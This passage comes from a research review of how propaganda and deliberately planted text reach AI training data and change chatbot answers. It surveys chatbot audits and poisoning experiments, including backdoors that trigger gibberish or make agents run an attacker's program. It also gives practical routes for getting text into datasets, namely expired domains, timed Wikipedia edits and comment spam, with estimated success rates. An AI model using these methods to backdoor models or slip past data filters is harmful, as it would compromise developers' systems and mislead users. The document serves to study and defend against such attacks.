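NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the most useful recent audit, compares chatbots with ordinary search engines. Journalists worked with NewsGuard on 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral and a leading question for each and put all 30 to six chatbots in July. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

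To meet NPR's fairly strict standard, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, because it attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that many failed answers still gave useful context, and that the questions were rare.

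NPR counted only complete failures in its comparison with search engines. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the claim at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant result on its first page repeated the claim uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claims most of the time. The AI tools cited state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them.

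So people who use a chatbot for these questions may see less unchallenged propaganda than people who click through search results. But Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that in his own work AI tools gave more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, which supports the data-void explanation. Claude also cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. Those sources may have caused the failures, or there may have been little else to find.

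In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China claims. The chatbots repeated the claims more often in Mandarin (33% of the time) than in English (24%). Chinese-made chatbots did worse. Seven of them failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026), though their developers may have deliberately trained them to give such answers.

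| Audit | Claims and prompts | Chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims; neutral, leading and malign prompts | 10 | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral questions | 4 (416 answers) | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in that month's news | 10 | 35% repeated the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 Russian, Chinese or Iranian claims; neutral and leading questions | 6 (180 answers) | About 25% didn't clearly debunk it |
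| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | 10 pro-China claims; typical user prompts | 11 | 24% in English and 33% in Mandarin repeated the claim |

Two other 2026 studies counted citations and got more alarming results. One found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). The other found that four chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of their answers on foreign policy, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

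Counting citations is a poor way to measure influence. In the Alyukov study, 30 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda didn't support the false claim, although ten of them said there were "conflicting reports", which gives the site more credit than it deserves. Totals for state-controlled media also depend on which outlets count as state-controlled. State Media Monitor, a database that NPR used, classes Al Jazeera as state-controlled, and in 2025 it moved Voice of America's parent agency into that category from the independent one.

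### What Common Crawl has saved

All of these chatbots could search the web, so the audits provide little evidence about training. DFRLab investigated training more directly in April 2026 by checking whether propaganda had reached Common Crawl and whether a model could reproduce it from memory.

In November 2024, Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site. A year later it held roughly 40,000. Common Crawl releases about 2 billion pages at a time, so even if all 40,000 were in a single release, they would make up about one page in 50,000.

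The recitation test used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. A base model has been through pretraining but not post-training, so it continues whatever text it receives instead of answering questions like an assistant. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article and compared its continuation with the original. A long word-for-word match is very unlikely to happen by chance, so it is good evidence that the article, or a copy of it, was in the training data.

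| Material | What Common Crawl held | What Llama 3.1 405B reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on American "biolabs" in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Nearly the whole text |
| RRN, a site of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Nothing |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Pages without their text, in every case checked | Nothing |
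| Press release from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, which Glassbridge sites also carried | Readable text | Nearly the whole text |

Scrapers could not have collected the Glassbridge articles for training, because the sites load them by script. The press releases on the same sites were served as ordinary text. Llama could also recite phone numbers and web addresses from announcements by PR firms linked to the network.

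DFRLab thinks the many saved copies explain why Llama could recite the RT article. That seems likely, and copying may also explain why it could recite the press release, since companies send those out to be copied. The nearly 10,000 RRN pages might have been mostly different articles that appeared only once or twice each, or Meta might have filtered them out. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities. Models also learn from a lot of text they can't recite, so the RRN result doesn't prove that the site had no influence on Llama.

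The test can't show whether Pravda has got propaganda into AI models, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023. Eleven months later, Common Crawl still held only 37 pages from the English-language site. If the model had failed to recite Pravda articles, the obvious reason would be that its training data contained few, if any, of them. A useful test needs a large base model with training data from 2025 or later, and few developers release such models.

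Even with a newer model, researchers would have trouble tracing its output to Pravda. The network copies RT and TASS, so a model that reproduces a Pravda article may have learned it from the original. Researchers would need to look for wording that appears only on the Pravda sites, which might include the network's characteristic mistranslations.

DFRLab nevertheless writes that this concentration of propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Its own results don't support that much confidence. RRN had about a quarter as many pages in the archive, and the researchers couldn't extract a single one of its articles from the model. They also say that pages in Common Crawl don't necessarily end up in training data. DFRLab has evidence only that the pages are in the archive. For its prediction to come true, developers would also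 have to use those crawls, the pages would have to get through their filters, and the training would have to change the model's answers.

The claim is more plausible for subjects or languages with little other text, where a few thousand pages could be a large part of what a model learns. DFRLab expects the problem to be worse outside English for this reason. It also cites an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to give models a backdoor, but training a model to react to a trigger is a different task from changing its answers about a war.

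Developers can also remove the Pravda sites, whose addresses researchers have published. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for 34 European languages. Its developers removed the sites, partly because they regard EU sanctions as requiring it. They also filtered other Russian-language text on subjects such as the war in Ukraine and LGBT rights, because Russian law punishes people who contradict the government on them. They admit that this heavy filtering may reduce the model's knowledge of Russian culture and society.

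### State media that doesn't hide

Openly state-run media are a much bigger presence in training data. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a filtered collection built from Common Crawl that developers use for pretraining. Its English part contains 8.26 million pages from Russian state media, about 200 times the number of Pravda pages that DFRLab found in the raw archive. (FineWeb spans twelve years and counts a page again each time a new crawl picks it up, so the gap in distinct articles is smaller.)

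State media from all countries combined still make up only about 0.2% of English pages in the 2025 crawls. But the share of those state media pages that came from outlets whose governments control what they publish rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The rest come from editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC. These figures use State Media Monitor's 2025 labels for every year, so Voice of America counts as controlled throughout. With labels from 2022, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

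The last part of the rise, from late 2024, happened mostly because independent publishers began to block crawlers, while controlled ones largely didn't. This resembles Akerlof's used-car market. Crawlers pay nothing, so publishers who expect payment withdraw, while those who want to spread their governments' views stay.

In some smaller languages, state media supply a large share of the available text. They account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual companion dataset, and more than half of those pages come from state-controlled outlets.

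*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents the best evidence that such text affects models. The researchers searched CulturaX, another public training collection, for passages from Chinese state-coordinated media and found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language ones. That was about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

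They then tested whether commercial models had memorised this material by giving them the first half of distinctive state media phrases. The models completed the phrases correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web text.

To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, a small older model, and trained it further on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. DFRLab's study lacks this kind of controlled comparison. But text added at the very end of training probably has more effect than the same text scattered among trillions of words, so the experiment shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but not how much it has shifted those of any commercial model.

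The commercial models behave as the theory predicts. Nine people compared answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to governments where the press was less free. This last result is correlational, and state media may not be the only cause, because censorship and self-censorship also change what ordinary people write online.

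Messing, a co-author, repeated the tests on models from 2026 and found that they completed state media phrases at much higher rates than the older models had. The link with press freedom also appeared in the newer models.

State media can also affect a model's answers when the model is given their articles through retrieval. Li, Haider and colleagues asked four older models which country various disputed territories belong to, and supplied articles from the claimants' state media. A country's articles tended to move the answers towards its own claim, and articles in English, presumably written for foreign readers, had the strongest effect. When the researchers mixed articles from all the claimants, the models' answers agreed more across languages but matched Wikipedia less often.

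### A contract for "GPT framing"

ASP had to infer the Pravda network's purpose from its design, but in one American case the purpose is in a public filing. In September 2025, Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, registered his firm Clock Tower X as a foreign agent working for Israel. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) and Responsible Statecraft report that the contract includes "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The contract was worth $6 million until the end of that year, and the money came through the advertising company Havas, according to Sludge (2025).

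The contract has since grown to $46.5 million, the Quincy Institute (2026) reports, but it covers much more than influencing chatbots. At least 80% of the content was supposed to be tailored to young people on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, and The Intercept (2026) found that some of the money went to a company running a mass texting campaign. The filings, as reported, don't show how much Clock Tower X spent on the websites.

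Those sites present Israel's case on current events. Sludge (2026) reports that within days of the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026, they published articles saying Iranians had celebrated the strikes. Most get a few hundred visitors a month. Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he used websites to influence search results and chatbots, and said he had disclosed this in his filings. So sites with almost no readers can be meant for machines, which makes ASP's theory about Pravda somewhat more believable.

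There is a little evidence that chatbots use the sites. When the news outlet Drop Site asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States, it answered "Yes" and listed one of Parscale's sites as its top source. Copilot cited his sites too, and both chatbots found the pages through retrieval. These examples are single answers, and nobody knows what the chatbots would have said without the sites. American law requires each site to carry a notice that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of Israel, and the sites do, but someone who reads only the chatbot's answer may never see it.

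According to the Washington Examiner, the contract sets "sentiment movement" among the people Clock Tower X reaches as the measure of its work. That is hard to measure among people who only talked to a chatbot, because neither the firm nor its client can see those conversations. So the firm may be able to satisfy its client without changing many chatbot answers.

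## How much planted text does it take to change a model?

Several teams have trained models on known amounts of planted text to measure its effect. They assumed that the attacker had already got the text into the dataset.

The amount depends heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce nonsense whenever a certain string of characters appeared in its input. Noticeably shifting a model's preference between two brands took thousands of short texts, and later training removed most of the effect.

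### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes at half and double that ratio. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

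The planted behaviour was a simple backdoor that was supposed to make the model continue with gibberish if the input contained the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for text that looks random. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

One hundred documents didn't work on any model. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 at every size, but it varied. Graphs published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, show a rise of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, the rise was similar at all four sizes.

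The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data but only 0.00016% of the largest model's. The gibberish generally appeared once a model had been trained on 100 to 250 planted documents, however much clean text it had also been trained on.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the planted share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had been trained on.

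The researchers also tested fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The backdoor made a chatbot comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed about as many planted examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. This matters to developers who buy data because they often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, some of whom work through rented accounts.

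### Why a fixed number is worse than a fixed share

Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data. If that share were always the 0.0035% that worked on the smallest model, the attacker would need about 5,400 documents of the same length for the 13-billion-parameter model. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens, which is less than OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, would require more than 200,000.

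If only the number of planted documents matters, 250 might be enough in all of these cases. A developer then couldn't dilute the planted text by collecting more data. That would even help the attacker, since a larger crawl takes in more sites where someone could plant text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the extra clean text.

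A saboteur who wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different problem. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random corruption raises a model's perplexity on ordinary text. Their results roughly fit this formula:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the corrupted share of the training data, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Adding clean data lowers ε, which reduces this kind of damage.

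How much it helps to reduce the corrupted share of the data, ε, depends on the exponent a. The researchers prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with ε around the best clean model, a should generally be 2. Cutting the corrupted share to a tenth of its size would then cut the damage to a hundredth. But the exponents they measured weren't whole numbers and varied with model size and training time.

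To explain this, Halder and colleagues built a simplified model in which a few rare examples carry a lot of information. A parameter q describes how rare the extreme examples are. The exponent is q/(q + 2) if the number of things to learn grows along with the data, and 2 − 2/q if data is plentiful by comparison. With q = 2, these are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the corrupted share to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second. They didn't test backdoors or false claims about particular subjects, so their findings don't contradict the 250-document result.

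### A trigger has no competition

A rare trigger appears almost nowhere in clean training data, so the model learns what follows it almost entirely from the planted documents. A developer can add a trillion tokens of unrelated clean text without teaching the model that something else should follow the trigger.

The 250 figure doesn't carry over to belief manipulation such as advertising or propaganda, which has no trigger because its purpose is to change the answers that ordinary users get. If a marketer plants 250 pages saying that one brand of car is more reliable than another, the model also learns from owners' forums, magazine tests and the rival's own advertising. A larger crawl will probably bring in more of this competing text.

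Planted text has less competition from other text when it is about an obscure product or in a language such as Uyghur, where state media supply a large share of the pages that Li and colleagues counted.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested how training on directly conflicting true and false statements affects models. They took pretrained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained them further on statements about 52 items, such as the capital of France, and varied the share of statements that were false.

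| Share of false statements | Answers that matched the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

So the true statements seem to have offered some protection. But the total amount of training stayed the same, so a higher share of false statements also meant more of them, and the experiment can't show whether the share or the number mattered. The training text also contained only statements about these items, whereas a real crawl would spread them among billions of unrelated pages.

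Common facts shifted more than specialised ones, although pretraining had presumably included far more text about the common facts. This complicates the argument about competition, because a lot of correct text earlier in training may not protect a model much if the newest text contradicts it. That is a problem for developers that keep updating a model with fresh crawls.

Commentators often ignore the difference between backdoors and beliefs. DFRLab, for instance, says the experiment shows that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of very large, highly capable models, although the models in the experiment learned only to produce gibberish after a trigger.

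Search Engine Journal's *AI Poisoning* applies the result to marketing. It advises companies to deal with hostile text about their brands "before it hits that magic number of 250". The article says it would be hard to convince a model that the moon is made of cheese, because there is so much evidence against it, but suggests that a false claim about a product's safety record could work. That is plausible for a product few people write about, but the experiment provides no evidence for it. A backdoor wouldn't help the attacker much, since a customer asking about the product is unlikely to type the trigger.

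Some news reports also overstated how widely the result applies. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM* reported that this small amount of text can disrupt models "regardless of their size", although the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters. Anthropic described the experiment more cautiously in its announcement, as covering "simple backdoors" with "low-stakes behaviors", and said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

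### Citroen or Renault?

Graf and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to what a marketer would want. They tried to make models favour Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each training run, they mixed 40 short texts praising the favoured company into ordinary web data, repeating the texts until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

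The models then went through instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example conversations, none of which contained planted text. Before and after this step, the researchers compared the probability each model assigned to a sentence favouring one company with the probability it assigned to the same sentence with the company names swapped. A score of 50% would mean no overall preference.

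At the largest size and the lowest rate, the model scored 63.7% after pretraining, a rise of 11.2 points over a clean model's 52.5%. After instruction tuning, the rise was only 2.3 points. The table shows the rise in points at the lowest and highest rates.

| Parameters | 0.001%, after pretraining | 0.001%, after instruction tuning | 0.1%, after pretraining | 0.1%, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
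| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

For the largest model, planting a hundred times as much text added almost eight points after pretraining, but only 0.3 points after instruction tuning. A marketer would have gained almost nothing from the extra text. Some of the remaining effects are small enough that they could be due to chance. The experiment used only three pairs of companies, with 20 test questions for each, and the 709-million-parameter model showed a smaller effect at the highest rate than at the lowest.

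Graf and colleagues also planted the text without labels marking it as a conversation, which makes it harder for filters to spot. This version shifted the models about as much during pretraining, but after instruction tuning it had practically no effect on the two largest models.

The larger models trained on more data, so a 0.001% share of planted text came to about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. This may be why larger models look easier to sway during pretraining in the 0.001% column.

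However, the larger model shifted at least as much as the smaller one when both read similar amounts of planted text. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points (at the 0.01% rate), and about 284,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1, even though the larger model had read eleven times as much other text. So the number of planted texts may matter more than their share for brand preferences too, at least before instruction tuning. Perhaps ordinary web pages contain few direct comparisons of these companies, so little other text counteracts the planted texts.

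Even so, at roughly 50 tokens each, 284,000 tokens is more than 5,000 short comments, much more than 250. None of these experiments kept the number of planted texts fixed while varying the amount of genuine text about the same brands, which researchers would need to do to find out how much competition matters.

### What survives later training

In the main earlier study of this question, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that the effects of planted text could last. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, planted text made up 0.1% of the data. The models then went through instruction tuning and preference training on pairs of better and worse answers.

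The researchers tried to plant four behaviours, and three of them survived:

- **Gibberish after a trigger:** The poisoned models produced it for up to 100% of prompts.
- **Repeating a private prompt after a trigger:** Models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a hand-written attack.
- **Complying with harmful requests after a trigger:** This did not measurably survive. The trigger often made the answers incoherent, but not consistently more harmful.
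- **Preferring a chosen product or false claim, without a trigger:** Poisoned models consistently leaned towards the planted answer. For example, a finished 7-billion-parameter model claimed that Texas was slightly smaller than California.

Zhang and colleagues tested lower rates only for the gibberish attack. It clearly survived at 0.001%, or about a million planted tokens, but not at 0.0001%. This fits the later finding that 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) were too few and 250 were enough.

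The beliefs were planted with far more text. The 0.1% rate amounts to 100 million planted tokens, or about a million for each of the 100 comparisons. That is roughly twice as many as Graf's largest model was trained on at the lowest rate, but only about a fiftieth as many as at the highest rate, where instruction tuning still removed most of the effect. The two teams used different post-training data and different comparisons, and either difference could explain why one found more lasting effects.

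Safety training overwrote the harmful-request backdoor planted during pretraining, but a similar backdoor worked when Souly's team planted it during fine-tuning. Text that a developer buys for post-training is followed by less training that could overwrite its effects, so planted text in a small purchase could do more damage than the same text on a crawled page.

In a newer paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, again with 0.1% planted text. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer. This later training was done without planted text and included reinforcement learning, where a program checks whether the agent has completed a task. The planted backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program that the attacker controlled.

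The team tested two triggers, a rare string hidden in something the agent reads and an ordinary-looking file path that could appear in a user's own request. After all the later training, the file path triggered the command for 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. The rare string triggered it for only 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%, respectively.

In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. That makes sense for an attacker who can wait for many users to come along, but the risk on any one attempt is lower. A rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts could mean a success rate of only about 8% per attempt.

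Poisoned agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. A developer that checked only for a drop in performance would have missed the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues also reduced the planted text to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, in one run of the largest model. The rare string still triggered the command for 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The researchers attribute some of their low-rate results to chance, because the rate was only 0.8% in a run with twenty times as much planted text. But the same agents never issued the command without the string.

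Three of these experiments happened to include runs with about half a million planted tokens, and the results were very different.

| Planted behaviour | Model and training data | Planted tokens | After pretraining | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 420,000 | Clear success | Not tested |
| Preference for a company (Graf and colleagues) | 1.3 billion parameters, 52 billion tokens | 520,000 | Up 11.2 points | Up 2.3 points |
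| Running an attacker's program (Hu and colleagues) | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 500,000 | Little effect | 1.4% of prompts, in 32 attempts |

The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ, but it suggests that the number of documents needed to poison a model varies.

The findings on model size also seem to conflict. Backdoors in agents survived better in larger models, while instruction tuning removed more of the brand preference from larger ones. One possible reason is that clean training examples almost never contain the trigger, so they do little to correct a backdoor, but they do teach a model how to answer ordinary questions about products. None of the researchers tested this explanation.

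### Medical falsehoods

The best-known case in which a small share of false text appeared to do harm without a trigger comes from medicine. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the American government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers worked, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

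A thousandth of a percent is about six times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly's largest model. It is a share of all the training data, most of which has nothing to do with medicine, so it can be a large part of the text about one vaccine or drug. The result therefore doesn't mean that a few false pages can outweigh a large medical literature.

Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes the finding too broadly when it says the "entire training set" becomes likely to spread errors, because the researchers targeted medical topics. A model can also become more likely to give harmful answers without being wrong most of the time. But even a small increase in that risk matters in medicine, where one bad answer about a dose could injure someone.

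### From the laboratory to a commercial model

The largest model in these experiments trained on far less text than commercial models do. If 250 documents still worked in a training set of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.000004% of the data. Hu and colleagues expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, since the backdoor grew stronger with each increase in model size. Their worry is reasonable, but results from three model sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, are a weak basis for predicting the behavior of models hundreds of times larger.

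Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers test this themselves by planting harmless backdoors at several rates in their large training runs and checking which ones remain at the end. This would cost little compared with the training and would be much more informative than extrapolating from small models.

Another large gap in the evidence is the effect of later training. Souly's team didn't post-train its pretrained models, though it did continue training the English-to-German model on clean text, which slowly weakened the backdoor. Graf's team used only instruction tuning. The agent experiment used the most extensive later training, but this concentrated on command-line tasks and was much simpler than a commercial assistant's. Many developers, including Olmo 3's, also train on carefully chosen text between pretraining and post-training, and these studies don't show whether planted behaviour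 survives that stage.

The behaviours were also simple, since gibberish and a fixed command are easy to define and count. A saboteur might prefer a coding assistant that occasionally adds a subtle security flaw suited to each program, and a propagandist might want a slightly more sympathetic account of a war. Either could take more planted text and would be harder to measure.

The researchers put the planted text straight into the training data, which a real attacker usually can't do. Anthropic argues that getting text included was already the main obstacle, because an attacker who could guarantee that one page got in could make that page longer. All 250 documents have to reach the model, so an attacker who expects to lose most of them must publish many more than 250.

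## How much planted text survives crawling and filtering?

Most planted text never reaches a training dataset, because crawlers miss some pages and filters remove most of the rest. By the best available estimate, a comment on a randomly chosen web page has about a 0.13% chance of being included, so getting 250 documents in this way would take about 190,000 attempts. An attacker who chooses pages carefully can do much better. Filters remove text mostly because of how the page looks, and hardly ever because the text is wrong.

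### Expired web addresses

Early research on data poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could get material into a dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, looked for ways to do it. Their main targets were datasets of captioned images. These usually contain only the captions and the images' web addresses, because storing billions of images is expensive and redistributing them is legally risky. Anyone training on such a dataset has to download the images from those addresses.

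By the time someone downloads the images in a dataset, some of their web addresses may have new owners. People rent domain names, and when someone stops paying, anyone can take over the domain and put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the dataset and those who download it later see different images at the same address.

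In 2023, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 images, for about $60 a year. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out because compiling it had taken almost a year. By then, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000 in total.

The researchers bought some of these domains to see how many people still downloaded the datasets. Their server returned an error instead of an image, and over six months it logged more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed both owner and images. The only match was a speculator's domain that showed advertisements, so they found no sign that anyone had used the attack.

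Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers list a cryptographic hash with each image's web address. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. A downloader can therefore discard images that no longer match their hashes. Six datasets added hashes, and the most popular downloading tool can now check them. LAION (2024) later re-released its largest dataset after removing links to suspected child abuse images, and heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports that the new version lists a hash for each image.

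Rejecting every image whose hash has changed also throws away many harmless ones, because websites often resize or re-compress images. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. LAION-400M's maintainers therefore made the hashes optional, and three datasets released after the paper first appeared had none. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still describes securing web-scale datasets as future work.

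Attackers can also get text into the official Wikipedia snapshots that developers train on, even though editors usually remove vandalism within minutes. The snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before its turn. Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 6.5% of such edits would get into a snapshot of the English Wikipedia, with a median of 8.2% for the other languages they studied. They suggested visiting articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day, which would let editors remove 90% of bad edits instead of 50%. They told Wikipedia about the problem but don't report whether it changed the process.

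Hashes can't protect Common Crawl in the same way, because nobody has a trusted original to compare its pages with. Common Crawl saves the pages themselves, so an attacker can't swap the text after the crawl. But the attacker only needs to have the text on a page when the crawler visits.

### Comments on other people's pages

Many websites let strangers add text to their pages. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely planted comments are to end up in training data, without posting any on real sites. They took pages that Common Crawl had saved in December 2025, replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers of about 38 words, and ran the pages through the public tools behind Olmo 3.

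| Step | Share that gets through | Share left of all pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page reaches the quality threshold | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of pages. The inclusion probability is therefore:

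0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Dividing 250 by this probability gives about 190,000 attempts. (The paper's introduction gives the probability as 0.15% instead, which would mean about 170,000.) Graf and colleagues think automated commenting software could make that many attempts.

The 190,000 attempts include pages with nowhere to comment, which an attacker can skip. On pages with comments, the inclusion probability is about 4% (0.719 × 0.055), so getting 250 documents included would take only about 6,300 comments.

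The estimate may understate how hard it is to post those comments. In another count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% had a form people could use without an account. If an attacker without accounts tried pages at random, that alone would raise the 190,000 to about 820,000. A saved page also doesn't show whether a spam filter or moderator would have removed the comment. The estimate covers only pages that Common Crawl has already saved, but a real comment has to stay up until the crawler returns.

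It's also doubtful that 250 comments would be enough. The 250 documents that gave Souly's models a backdoor contained about 1,700 tokens each. A 38-word comment has roughly 50, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as much planted text. The comparable experiments on brand preferences used more text than 5,000 short comments contain. If 0.13% of random attempts succeed, getting 5,000 comments into a dataset would take roughly four million attempts, and later training might still undo most of the effect.

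Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Olmo 3's data. But to reach that share, an attacker would have to comment on every page that carries comments, which is around 68 million comments for a Common Crawl release of about 2 billion pages.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

Anyone can pay an advertising network to show text on thousands of websites at once, but Common Crawl generally doesn't capture those ads. An ordinary web page contains only an empty slot and a script that fetches the ad when a person opens the page. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it saves the slot without the ad. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million ad slots in its archive and found no text ads.

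They then loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most ads now appeared, but 76% of the slots held a separate document embedded in the page, whose text the crawler couldn't extract. Another 6% contained readable text, but it consisted of Google's suggestions for further topics and stray program code, none of it written by an advertiser.

This result applies only to ads that networks place automatically. The researchers left out sponsored articles and referral links, which publishers put on the page themselves. A sponsored article is ordinary page text, so a crawler can save it like any other article.

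Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text by putting several kinds into pages that had passed the filters, then having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
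| An instruction repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| The trigger in a harmful exchange | 6.7% |
| The harmful content of that exchange | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting removes most strings that look like mistakes, because they add nothing to the page's meaning. A claim about cars is part of that meaning, so a faithful paraphrase will usually include it. Rewriting is therefore a weak defence against belief manipulation but a fairly good one against backdoors with odd triggers, provided the developer doesn't also train on the original pages. Graf and colleagues didn't test natural-looking triggers, such as the ordinary file path in the agent experiment, and those might survive more often.

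### Tarpits and Poison Fountain

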